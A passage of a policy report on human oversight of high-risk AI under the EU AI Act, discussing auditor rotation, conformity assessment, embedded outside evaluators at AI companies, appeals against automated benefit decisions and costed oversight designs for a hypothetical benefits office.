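Laux's principle of periodical mandates would have auditors change regularly. The evidence from Gujarat is discouraging, because the old system already limited an audit firm to three years with a plant, and false reports were still common. An auditor who has to leave one plant wants another to hire it, and a reputation for leniency also helps it get hired.

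More evidence comes from financial auditing, where rotation can mean changing the whole audit firm or only the partner in charge. When the United States reformed its audit law in 2002, three former chairmen of its securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change audit firms, but lawmakers required only partners to rotate.

EU law requires independent audits and auditor rotation for listed companies, banks and insurers. Under Regulation (EU) No 537/2014, an audit firm may normally audit such a client for at most ten years and must then wait four years before auditing it again. Member states may extend the limit to 20 years if the company holds a public tender for the audit, or to 24 if it appoints joint auditors. The partners in charge must step down after at most seven years and wait at least three before returning.

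Studies of changing audit firms mostly find that audit quality is lower in the new firm's first years. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) found lower-quality accounts when the auditor had served only two or three years than when it had served four to eight. It found no decline after nine years or more. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more likely in an auditor's first three years.

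The usual explanation is that new auditors do not yet know the client. They have to learn how its business works and where its accounts are likely to go wrong, and they rely partly on managers who may want to hide problems. But companies in these studies generally chose when to change auditors. A company with something to hide may be more likely to switch, in which case its problems led to the short tenure.

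Italy provides a better comparison because it had long required listed companies to change audit firms after nine years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that the quality of accounts was lower in the first three years after a forced change than later. Fees were also unusually high in the outgoing firm's final year.

The evidence for changing partners is more favourable. In *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, a study of Australian companies, Carey and Simnett (2006) found that long-serving partners were less likely to warn that a struggling client might fail. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found in Chinese data that auditors required more corrections to accounts before publication, both in the year before a partner had to leave and in the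 new partner's first year.

The increase before the departure is the more interesting result, because the new partner had not yet taken over. A likely reason is that departing partners knew a successor would soon read their files. If so, rotation worked partly as a back-check. The firm also kept its records and most of the team, so it did not lose all its knowledge of the client when the partner left.

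All these studies infer audit quality from signs such as unusual accounting entries or bankruptcy warnings, because a company's true profit is hard to measure. Their results are therefore less certain than those from Gujarat, where researchers could measure the pollution again, and they do not show how long an AI auditor should serve. The results do give some support to the minus sign in Laux's table, which marks the harm that rotation may do to auditors' competence. An AI audit scheme could limit that harm by changing the lead auditor while keeping the firm, and by having the new lead repeat some of the previous lead's tests.

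### Who assesses high-risk systems under the AI Act?

Before sale, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment that covers Article 14. The provider often carries out this assessment itself, but under Article 43 the assessor depends on the type of system.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Who chooses the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, such as those for benefits, hiring, education and border control | The provider | No outside assessor |
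| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body | The provider |
| Biometric systems for which such standards are missing or only partly followed | A notified body | The provider |
| Biometric systems in the previous row that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use | The market surveillance authority | The Act |
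| AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | Usually a notified body, under the law for that product | Usually the provider |

Most systems listed in Annex III therefore need no outside assessment before sale. The company that sells fraud software to the benefits office checks its own quality management and technical documentation, then signs a declaration that the system complies. Plants in Gujarat had less freedom, since even under the old system they had to hire an outside auditor.

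Where a notified body is involved, the provider generally chooses it and pays its fees. The body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its staff may not have helped to design or market such systems, and it may not offer consultancy that would compromise its independence. These rules should prevent an auditor from assessing its own work or owning a share of the client, but they do much less to prevent it from favouring a client whose repeat business it wants.

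Under the Act, a national authority designates and monitors notified bodies, and the Commission must investigate where there are reasons to doubt a body's competence. But the Act does not require a second body to repeat a sample of the first body's tests, and it does not tie a notified body's fee to its accuracy.

During the four or five years that a certificate can last, the notified body must periodically audit the provider's quality management and approve changes that could affect compliance. These checks still cover only the provider, so a notified body could certify that a system allows good oversight without ever meeting the people who oversee it.

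The provider can choose its assessor in every case in the table except one, a biometric system for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities. A public authority acts as the notified body for these systems. This arrangement shares the most important feature of random assignment in Gujarat, which is that the company cannot pick a lenient assessor. Some conflict of interest remains, because the assessor and the customer are both parts of the state.

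After a system goes on sale, market surveillance authorities can demand documents, test the system and order the provider to withdraw it. Providers neither choose nor pay these authorities, which makes them the most independent check that most Annex III systems will face. How well they deter violations will depend on how often they check systems. Auditors in Gujarat knew that one reading in five would be repeated, but the Act sets no minimum share of systems that authorities must test. For the benefits office's software, outside checking is therefore limited to a possible inspection after it is in use.

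### Evaluators inside frontier AI companies

Some of the closest outside checks on AI in 2026 have taken place at the companies that build the most capable models. These checks mostly concern catastrophic risks rather than overseers under Article 14, but they are a useful test of what outside checkers can achieve when a company gives them access.

Earlier arrangements gave outsiders much less. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, insisted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that nobody should think it had audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It had worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

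On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members also received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require redactions.

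In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, with no company veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
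| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Who selects the checker | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Both arrangements look most like the old system in Gujarat in the last row of the table. Anthropic also uses its freedom to choose. Ruberry (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

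METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no money from Anthropic for its assessment that autumn. It therefore had no fee to fear losing, but its work still depends on companies giving it access.

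So far, this dependence has not stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic publicly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and wrote that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An auditor in the old Gujarat system would hardly have written either review. The reviews show that METR can disagree in public, but they don't show whether it would notice every problem it should.

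Redaction has been the larger difficulty. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, including interviews with about fifteen people there. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, which is much better than not knowing, but they cannot check the reasoning.

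Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter of the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

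Byrne's second request is much like a back-check. Somebody other than METR could examine the evidence without publishing it, just as the colleges in Gujarat did not have to publish a factory's secrets to repeat a measurement. A parliamentary committee would need technical help to do this well, and a second evaluator with the same access might do it better. OpenAI has four assessors, but they will check each other only if their agreed scopes overlap.

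Even a fully verified report would leave the decision with the company. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that outsiders at most of these companies can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They want a supervisor with the authority to stop a system, and note that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks before a law made it binding. The evidence from Gujarat supports their concern about consequences, since the plants that cleaned up most were the ones with the most to fear from the regulator.

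Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, under a law signed in July. It is the first US state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Companies will then no longer be able to avoid criticism by choosing not to invite auditors. But the audits in Gujarat were also annual and compulsory, and auditors there still misreported more than a quarter of their readings. How much the Illinois audits reveal will depend heavily on who picks the auditors, who pays them and whether anyone repeats their tests.

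## Can appeals by affected people serve as oversight?

Contestation means that a person affected by a decision, or someone acting for them, formally challenges it. The institutional reading counts this as oversight because an applicant whose benefit the office has wrongly withheld has a strong reason to find the mistake, while an auditor may depend on the audited company for fees or access. Laux includes appeals among his six checks.

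The applicant also knows things the caseworker may not, such as that an unexplained payment came from a sister. Caseworkers have less reason to look for errors as a system improves, but an honest applicant who is wrongly flagged loses just as much money whether one flag in three is wrong or one in fifty.

An office that learned only from appeals would find out about honest applicants it had delayed but not about fraud it had missed, because nobody appeals when the system fails to flag them. Some fraudsters will appeal too, so someone has to tell them apart from the honest applicants.

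### Systems built to be contested

In *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, the legal scholar Marco Almada (2019) argues that a right to appeal is of little use if nobody designed the system with appeals in mind. The paper starts from the right to human intervention in data protection law and finds two problems with it. First, it is unclear whether the right covers only decisions with no human involvement or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. Second, even where the right clearly applies, people may lack the information they need to use it, or the human who intervenes may introduce new biases. Almada concludes that the means of contesting a decision must be required at every stage of a system's life.

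Almada, quoted in *Designing for Contestation* (2021), sets as a bare minimum that "users and third parties" can effectively seek human intervention. Including third parties matters because a sick applicant may need a relative or an advice centre to request it for them.

Sarra (2020) goes further in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, arguing that the right to contest is more than a right to human intervention or a general objection to the result. This seems correct. If a second caseworker opens the file, sees the same flag and confirms it, a human has intervened without answering the applicant's argument about the sister.

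At the benefits office, a contestable system would at least record which facts triggered each flag and let staff correct them and rerun the application. The letter to the applicant would give those facts in plain language. Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, highlights another part of Almada's approach, which is to have the people most likely to be affected help design the system. They might point out before launch that many families share a bank account.

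It is much less clear whether all this leads to better decisions. Yurrita and colleagues, who study contestable AI in public services, note that most earlier work on the subject is theoretical.

### What the law offers now

The applicant's main route is usually an ordinary appeal under national law, which can overturn a decision to refuse a benefit. An appeal may not help much with a hold, because many legal systems restrict appeals against preliminary steps. EU law adds three routes.

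| Route | Who can use it | What it provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a market surveillance authority (AI Act, Article 85) | Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has breached the Act | The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision | A new decision on the applicant's case |
| Explanation (AI Act, Article 86) | People significantly affected by a decision based on most Annex III systems, if they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | A right to have the decision changed |
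| Human intervention and contest (General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22(3)) | People subject to a solely automated decision that rests on a contract or their explicit consent | A human who intervenes, a chance to give their view, and a right to contest | Direct application to automated decisions that a law authorises |

An authority that receives an Article 85 complaint could find the fraud system unlawful without considering whether the applicant is owed money. The Act also sets no deadline for a reply. Data protection law is stricter, because a person can sue an authority that does not update them on their complaint within three months.

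Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it helps most where a person made the final decision with a system's help. The applicant must first know that a system was involved, and Article 26(11) will require deployers to tell them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) records that the AI omnibus fixed the starting date for this duty too.

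The gap in the last row matters for a public office because it would normally rely on a law rather than a contract or consent. That law must contain suitable safeguards. The regulation's preamble includes human intervention and a right to challenge the decision among them, but the binding minimum list in Article 22(3) does not cover decisions based on such a law.

### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

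The Court of Justice has since dealt with both of Almada's problems, in two cases about credit scores.

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied an unfavourable score. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to delete the errors. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

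The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would owe the woman no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the score was calculated. People can therefore contest a decisive score with the agency that produced it, and adding a human at the end of the process no longer guarantees that it falls outside Article 22.

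The benefits office's most legally exposed step is the automatic hold, because losing several weeks' income is plausibly a significant effect. If so, the city needs a law that authorises automated holds and protects applicants. For the referral to the fraud investigators, the legal risk depends more on how caseworkers behave. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), recommends assessing the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. A caseworker who confirms sixty flags an hour would do badly on diligence.

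*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, concerned the information people need to challenge an automated decision. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the customer had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer spent years trying to find out why. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing that ruling considered its explanation sufficient.

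The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand. Handing over a complex formula does not meet this requirement, but the company may meet it by showing how much different personal data would have changed the result, for instance that the customer would have passed with one more year at the same address. A company that invokes trade secrets can no longer simply refuse and must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

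An American case shows how much such information can matter in a dispute over benefits. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 when a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm. She could no longer afford to stay in her family home. A federal court sided with her because the contractor had not disclosed which factors the algorithm used or given an individual reason for the result. She did not have to prove that the algorithm was wrong, which would have been very hard without seeing it.

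Neither European ruling solves the last part of Almada's second problem, that the human may review the case badly. An appeals officer who defers to the system needs checking as much as a caseworker does. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works, and warns that without it, oversight could even make things worse for the people affected.

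### Will Article 22 change?

The AI omnibus adopted in 2026 did not change Article 22 of the GDPR, but a separate data protection bill that is still pending would. The Commission's proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to giving up a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

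National governments have resisted part of this. Their first compromise draft dropped the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft dated 21 May, seems to restore the point about contracts but keeps the wording as a right. It also keeps human intervention, the chance to give one's view and the right to contest the decision. A joint committee draft in the Parliament from June largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

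The governments agreed on their position on 21 October, and the Parliament expects to settle its own in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Negotiations can start only after that, so Article 22 still applies in its original form. The point about contracts would matter much more to banks and phone companies than to the benefits office.

### Compensation

A successful appeal releases the payment but does not make up for an eviction in the meantime. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission took the proposal off its work programme on 11 February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that no replacement is planned.

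The new Product Liability Directive remains, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It has its own disclosure duties, and it lets courts presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, so it will help someone hurt by a faulty medical device far more than someone whose sickness benefit arrived six weeks late.

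That applicant has two better options. Data protection law allows claims for financial and non-financial damage caused by a breach, however minor the damage, but the applicant must prove it. National law on the liability of public authorities may also help, though it varies widely between countries. Under both, the applicant bears most of the burden of finding out what went wrong inside the office, which the withdrawn directive was meant to reduce.

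### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Throughout the Dutch childcare benefits affair, parents could object and go to court, but for years this did little to help most of them. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the tax administration reclaimed childcare benefit from tens of thousands of parents, often tens of thousands of euros each. A parent who could not prove a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Officials treated many such parents as fraudsters and denied them ordinary repayment plans.

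Part of the process resembled the one at the benefits office. From 2013 a risk model scored applications, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model used nationality as a risk factor and that staff were not told why an application had scored highly. However, much of the harm came from the strict repayment rule and from investigations of whole childminding agencies, neither of which needed a model. The affair is therefore better evidence about appeals against a benefits authority than about AI.

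Appeals failed mainly because the highest court for these cases, the Council of State's judicial division, accepted the tax administration's view that the law required full repayment. Lower courts mostly followed its rulings. In some cases the tax administration also sent judges incomplete files. A parent with a sympathetic case could be heard by a human judge and still lose, because the judge did not feel free to soften the repayment rule.

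Pressure from several sources finally worked. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed that many clients of one childminding agency had the same problem. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, but the tax administration did not act on this recommendation for most of them. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two persistent members of parliament then uncovered internal documents. The Council of State abandoned its strict interpretation in October 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and blamed the courts and parliament as well as the administration. The government resigned the following month.

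In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax administration had processed applicants' nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways. This would have been almost impossible to find through individual appeals, because each applicant could see only their own file and had no way of knowing that people of another nationality faced less scrutiny.

### How many people appeal, and how often they win

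Most people who could appeal do not. *Designing for Contestation* cites a survey by Myers West in which 245 users chose not to appeal. Some did not know how, and others did not expect a response.

British figures on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, are closer to the example. Claimants have taken fewer than one in ten initial decisions to a tribunal, but in recent years tribunals have ruled for the claimant in roughly two thirds of the cases they heard.

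The EU's Digital Services Act has produced figures on a far larger scale. It lets users challenge a platform's decision, such as the removal of a post, first with the platform and then before an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding. The European Commission counted 165 million challenges to platforms over about two years, and platforms reversed their decisions in about 30 percent of them. The independent bodies reviewed only some 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed.

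People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so success rates usually exaggerate the error rate, and it doesn't follow that half of all platform decisions are wrong. In a hypothetical office, 200 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. Twenty of the people it wronged appeal, along with ten whom it treated correctly, and a perfect panel upholds only the 20 valid appeals. The success rate is 67 percent, although only 20 percent of the original decisions were wrong. The other 180 errors remain uncorrected because nobody appealed them.

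A low number of appeals is poor evidence that a system works well. The people a wrong decision hurts most are often the least able to appeal, because serious illness, poor command of the language or fear of the authorities makes appealing harder. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, many of the affected parents had low incomes or a migration background. If only 1 percent of applicants appeal, the system may be working well, or the decision letter may not explain clearly how to appeal.

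Making appeals easier also means more work for reviewers. Pursuit raises the worry that human review of every contested decision could be too much for any team. An office with too few reviewers would probably rush the appeals just as it rushed the flags.

### Making one appeal count for many

Even a successful appeal may change nothing for the next applicant. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly across the year, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that such averages could not by themselves prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor stopped using the method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so others with the same problem did not hear of the ruling. The scheme collapsed only after a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019, with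 a class action under way.

Collective action is the most direct remedy because it challenges the method behind the decisions rather than a single decision. In the EU, people can authorise a non-profit body to bring data protection claims for them. Consumer organisations can also sue over breaches of the AI Act, but only to protect consumers against traders, so this probably excludes people claiming public benefits.

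Ombudsmen and equality bodies can compare many files and do not have to wait for the weakest applicants to come forward. Article 77 of the AI Act lets fundamental-rights authorities obtain documents and, if these are not enough, ask the market surveillance authority to have the system tested. In the Dutch affair, a test that changed only the applicant's nationality might have exposed the discrimination years earlier. But Article 77 does not allow these authorities to reopen individual cases, and the Dutch Ombudsman's experience suggests that an agency can ignore a good recommendation for a long time.

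Katyal gives a reason to keep courts involved as well. She borrows the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely's idea that judges should step in where the political process neglects minorities. This partly addresses the worry that elected councillors might neglect people on sickness benefit under Green's proposal.

The easiest improvement may be to require the office to reopen similar cases whenever an appeal reveals a general fault. The AI Act does not require this. Suppose the fraud system wrongly holds 300 applications in a year, 15 of those applicants appeal, and all 15 win. Ten of them had two employers, which the system had mistaken for a sign of fraud. If the office corrects only those 15 cases, 285 errors remain. If it must also recheck every held application from someone with two employers, and finds another 110 errors, 175 remain. The office would have to find those itself, because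 no appeal has revealed what went wrong in them.

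## What each reading would require of a benefits office

If a benefits office learns of its mistakes only through appeals, each mistake has already delayed someone's money by the time the office finds it. The office can decide much earlier who reads each flag, who checks that person's work and who may switch the system off. The three readings would require different decisions on these points.

### Three designs for one office

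Under the individual-overseer reading, the city spends its money on the caseworker. She gets fifteen minutes for each file instead of four, a screen that shows which facts triggered the flag, and practice on old files for which the trainers know the correct decision. She can reject a flag without asking anyone. The office keeps logs and monitors the system, as the Act requires, but nobody rereads her decisions.

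Under the institutional reading, two caseworkers from different teams judge each flagged application without seeing each other's verdict. The office releases the application as soon as one of them rejects the flag. An audit unit outside the benefits department rereads a random sample of confirmed flags each year, adds known false flags to the queue and can reopen any case. Since the audit unit can also make mistakes, another city's auditors reread a fifth of its sample.

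The two caseworkers should work in parallel. Sending the second caseworker only the flags that the first has confirmed would save time, but she would then know the first verdict as soon as she received the file.

Under approval before use, the office first tests its caseworkers on copies of real files, publishes the results and asks the city council for permission. The Parliament Magazine's article on oversight trials reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. If caseworkers are similar, the office cannot count on them improving with practice after the launch, which is a reason to test them early. Somebody still has to read the flags after the council votes, so the council would also have to approve a plan for daily oversight, which could be either of the other two designs.

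| | Individual overseer | Institutional checks | Approval before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews a flag | One caseworker | Two caseworkers, separately | Whoever the approved plan names |
| Who reviews the reviewers | Nobody routinely | The audit unit, whose work another city samples | Independent researchers before use, then whoever the plan names |
| What the office records | The system's logs and the caseworker's decisions | Also reasons, time per file, results on planted flags and appeals | Trial results with and without the system, then whatever the plan requires |
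| What it publishes | Its entry in the EU database | Also yearly figures on errors caught and missed | The full justification before the vote, then a yearly report |
| Who may stop the system | The caseworker or a manager on call | A manager, or the audit unit without the manager's consent | The people named in the plan, or the council by withdrawing approval |
| Staff time (invented figures) | 2,500 hours a year | About 5,100 hours a year | About 600 hours once, then the hours of the approved plan |

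The staff times are based on 10,000 flags a year and fifteen minutes per file. A full-time employee works roughly 1,600 hours a year, so even the first design needs more than one and a half people. "One caseworker" here means one reader for each file.

Every design needs someone with the power to stop the system. Article 26(5), as the German engineering association VDE summarises it, requires deployers to suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. An office would find that hard to do outside the software company's working hours if only the company could switch off the screening.

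### What the checks would catch

The following figures are also invented. Of the 10,000 flags a year, 500 are wrong, meaning the applicant is honest. A caseworker catches 40 percent of the wrong flags and, to keep the arithmetic simple, confirms every correct one. She releases 200 honest applicants and sends 9,800 applications to the fraud investigators, 300 of them from honest people.

A second caseworker who is equally able and judges independently catches 40 percent of those 300 errors, leaving 180. If she sees the first verdict and corrects only one in five, 240 remain. The experiments on second reviewers suggest that real offices could get either result, or a worse one.

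| Check added to the first caseworker | Further errors corrected | Errors left | Extra staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Independent second caseworker | 120 | 180 | 2,500 |
| Second caseworker who sees the first verdict | 60 | 240 | Up to 2,500 |
| Audit of 100 confirmed flags, with no power to reopen cases | 0 | 300 | 50 |
| Appeals, if a tenth of the 300 appeal and win | 30 | 270 | Depends on how many appeals fail |

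The independent second caseworker corrects the most errors, but each correction takes about 21 hours of work. If she tends to copy the first verdict, each correction can take about 42 hours. An office that uses a second caseworker should therefore make sure that she reaches her own verdict.

The audit looks useless in the table. A random sample of 100 of the 9,800 confirmed flags has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one wrong flag, and on average it will include three. If nobody can reopen those cases, about three honest people will remain under investigation even after the audit reports the errors. Even if someone can reopen them, about 297 errors will remain among the other confirmed flags.

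The auditor also has to recognise a wrong flag. If she catches only 40 percent of them, as the caseworker does, the chance that she finds at least one falls to about 71 percent. An audit therefore needs more time per file, or better evidence, than the original review. The 50 hours in the table allow thirty minutes for each file instead of fifteen, and the auditor could use some of that time to telephone the applicant.

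The audit is more useful for measuring how often the office fails, although 100 files is a small sample. If a perfect auditor finds three wrong flags, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent of all confirmed flags, or from 60 to more than 800 wrongly confirmed applications a year. A sample of 1,000 with 30 wrong flags would narrow the range to roughly 200 to 420 applications a year, but would take 500 hours.

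Planted flags measure the caseworker's own performance with less work. If she rejects 40 of 100 planted false flags, her true rejection rate is probably between 30 and 50 percent, and the test takes 25 hours of her time plus the time to prepare the files. The office should invent the applicants so that no real applicant waits for a payment because of the test.

The office may be able to find errors in even less time by studying the 200 flags that the caseworker rejected. Suppose that 80 of them concern people with two employers. At her catch rate, another 120 honest people with two employers are among the confirmed cases. If 1,000 of the confirmed applications come from people with two employers, rereading them all takes 250 hours. A caseworker who knows that the software wrongly flags such people might find 90 of the 120 errors, which is less than three hours per corrected error. The software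 company can then repair the fault for next year's applicants.

This works only when errors have a common cause that someone can recognise. If each of the 500 wrong flags has a different cause, the office would learn little from the rejected ones and would do better to add a second caseworker. A sensible office would probably begin with the audit, the planted flags and a study of its rejected flags. The first caseworker's time, the audit and the planted flags together take about 2,600 hours a year, only 3 percent more than the individual-overseer design. The office could then use the results to decide whether it needs a second caseworker for every file.

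In the third design, the council would vote on the same figures. Councillors might accept 300 wrongful referrals a year, refuse the system or approve it only with a second caseworker. They would also need to know how many wrongful referrals caseworkers make each year without the system.

The trial before the vote would include too few wrong flags to measure precisely how often caseworkers catch them. Only 5 percent of flags are wrong, so a trial with 500 flags would include about 25 wrong ones. If caseworkers caught ten, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 21 to 61 percent. The researchers could add more wrong flags, but people miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so caseworkers would probably catch a larger share in the trial than in an ordinary week, and the council would see an overly favorable result. A longer trial with the usual share of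 wrong flags would cost more but give the council a more useful estimate.

### From good practice to a legal expectation

Beyond the duties already in the Act, nothing yet obliges the office to choose the more demanding designs, though harmonised standards could change that. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have published a standard, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission submits it for citation in the Official Journal, and anyone who follows it is then presumed to comply. Companies may comply in another way, but they must then make their own case to the authorities.

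The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and expected them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, those six can go straight to publication after a favourable vote at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies and the public can comment.

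So far one standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole process. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026. The standard covers the provider's quality management and will do little to help the caseworker.

The draft standard prEN 18229-1 used to cover human oversight together with logging and transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, now lists three separate drafts, with human oversight in prEN 18229-3. The German standards body DIN published that draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

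Its table of contents, as listed by DIN, partly fits the institutional reading. It includes sections on retrospective review, overload and conflict, the review of oversight assignments, and testing for automation bias. Testing for this bias is clearly better than warning about it in the manual. But reviewer independence has its own heading only for remote biometric identification, and no heading covers publishing how well overseers perform.

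According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is also aimed mainly at organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which in the example means the software company. The standard could still affect the city through the instructions for use, which the city must follow. One section covers oversight measures that the deployer carries out, so a software company that follows the standard may have to tell its customers more precisely what to do.

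The international draft ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), would be more directly relevant to the city because it offers guidance to organisations of every type. It would not by itself give the office a presumption of compliance, but a city could use it as a checklist, and a court might take it as evidence of what careful organisations do.

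| Instrument | Latest status | Likely effect on the office |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 | Little direct effect |
| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Draft; German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 | Shapes the software and its instructions |
| ISO/IEC 42105, guidance on human oversight | Draft; comment period ended on 16 February 2026; still in development in July | Voluntary advice |
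| Commission guidelines on high-risk classification | Draft published on 19 May 2026 | Confirm that the duties apply |
| Commission guidelines on high-risk requirements and deployers' duties | Announced | Could specify what support and checking overseers need |

The European Commission's guidance may matter more to the city than any of the standards. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, but the Commission promises further guidelines on what providers and deployers of such systems must do. Addleshaw Goddard expects national market surveillance authorities to follow the Commission's guidelines even though they are not binding, and few cities will want to explain to an authority why they did not follow them too.

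Enforcement will have to supply the rest, and for Annex III systems it cannot begin before December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. The first authority to ask a city how often its caseworkers catch the system's errors would probably strengthen the institutional reading more than another round of drafting would. Until an authority or a court asks, the office can only guess how much checking it will have to show.

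### Should standards require disclosure?

Laux proposes that the standards require organisations to disclose how well their overseers perform. For the benefits office, such a standard would specify how many wrong flags to plant, how to plant them and how to report the result. The office would then have to publish that its caseworkers catch 40 percent of wrong flags. The standard would not set a minimum, so the council, journalists and applicants could argue about whether 40 percent is good enough.

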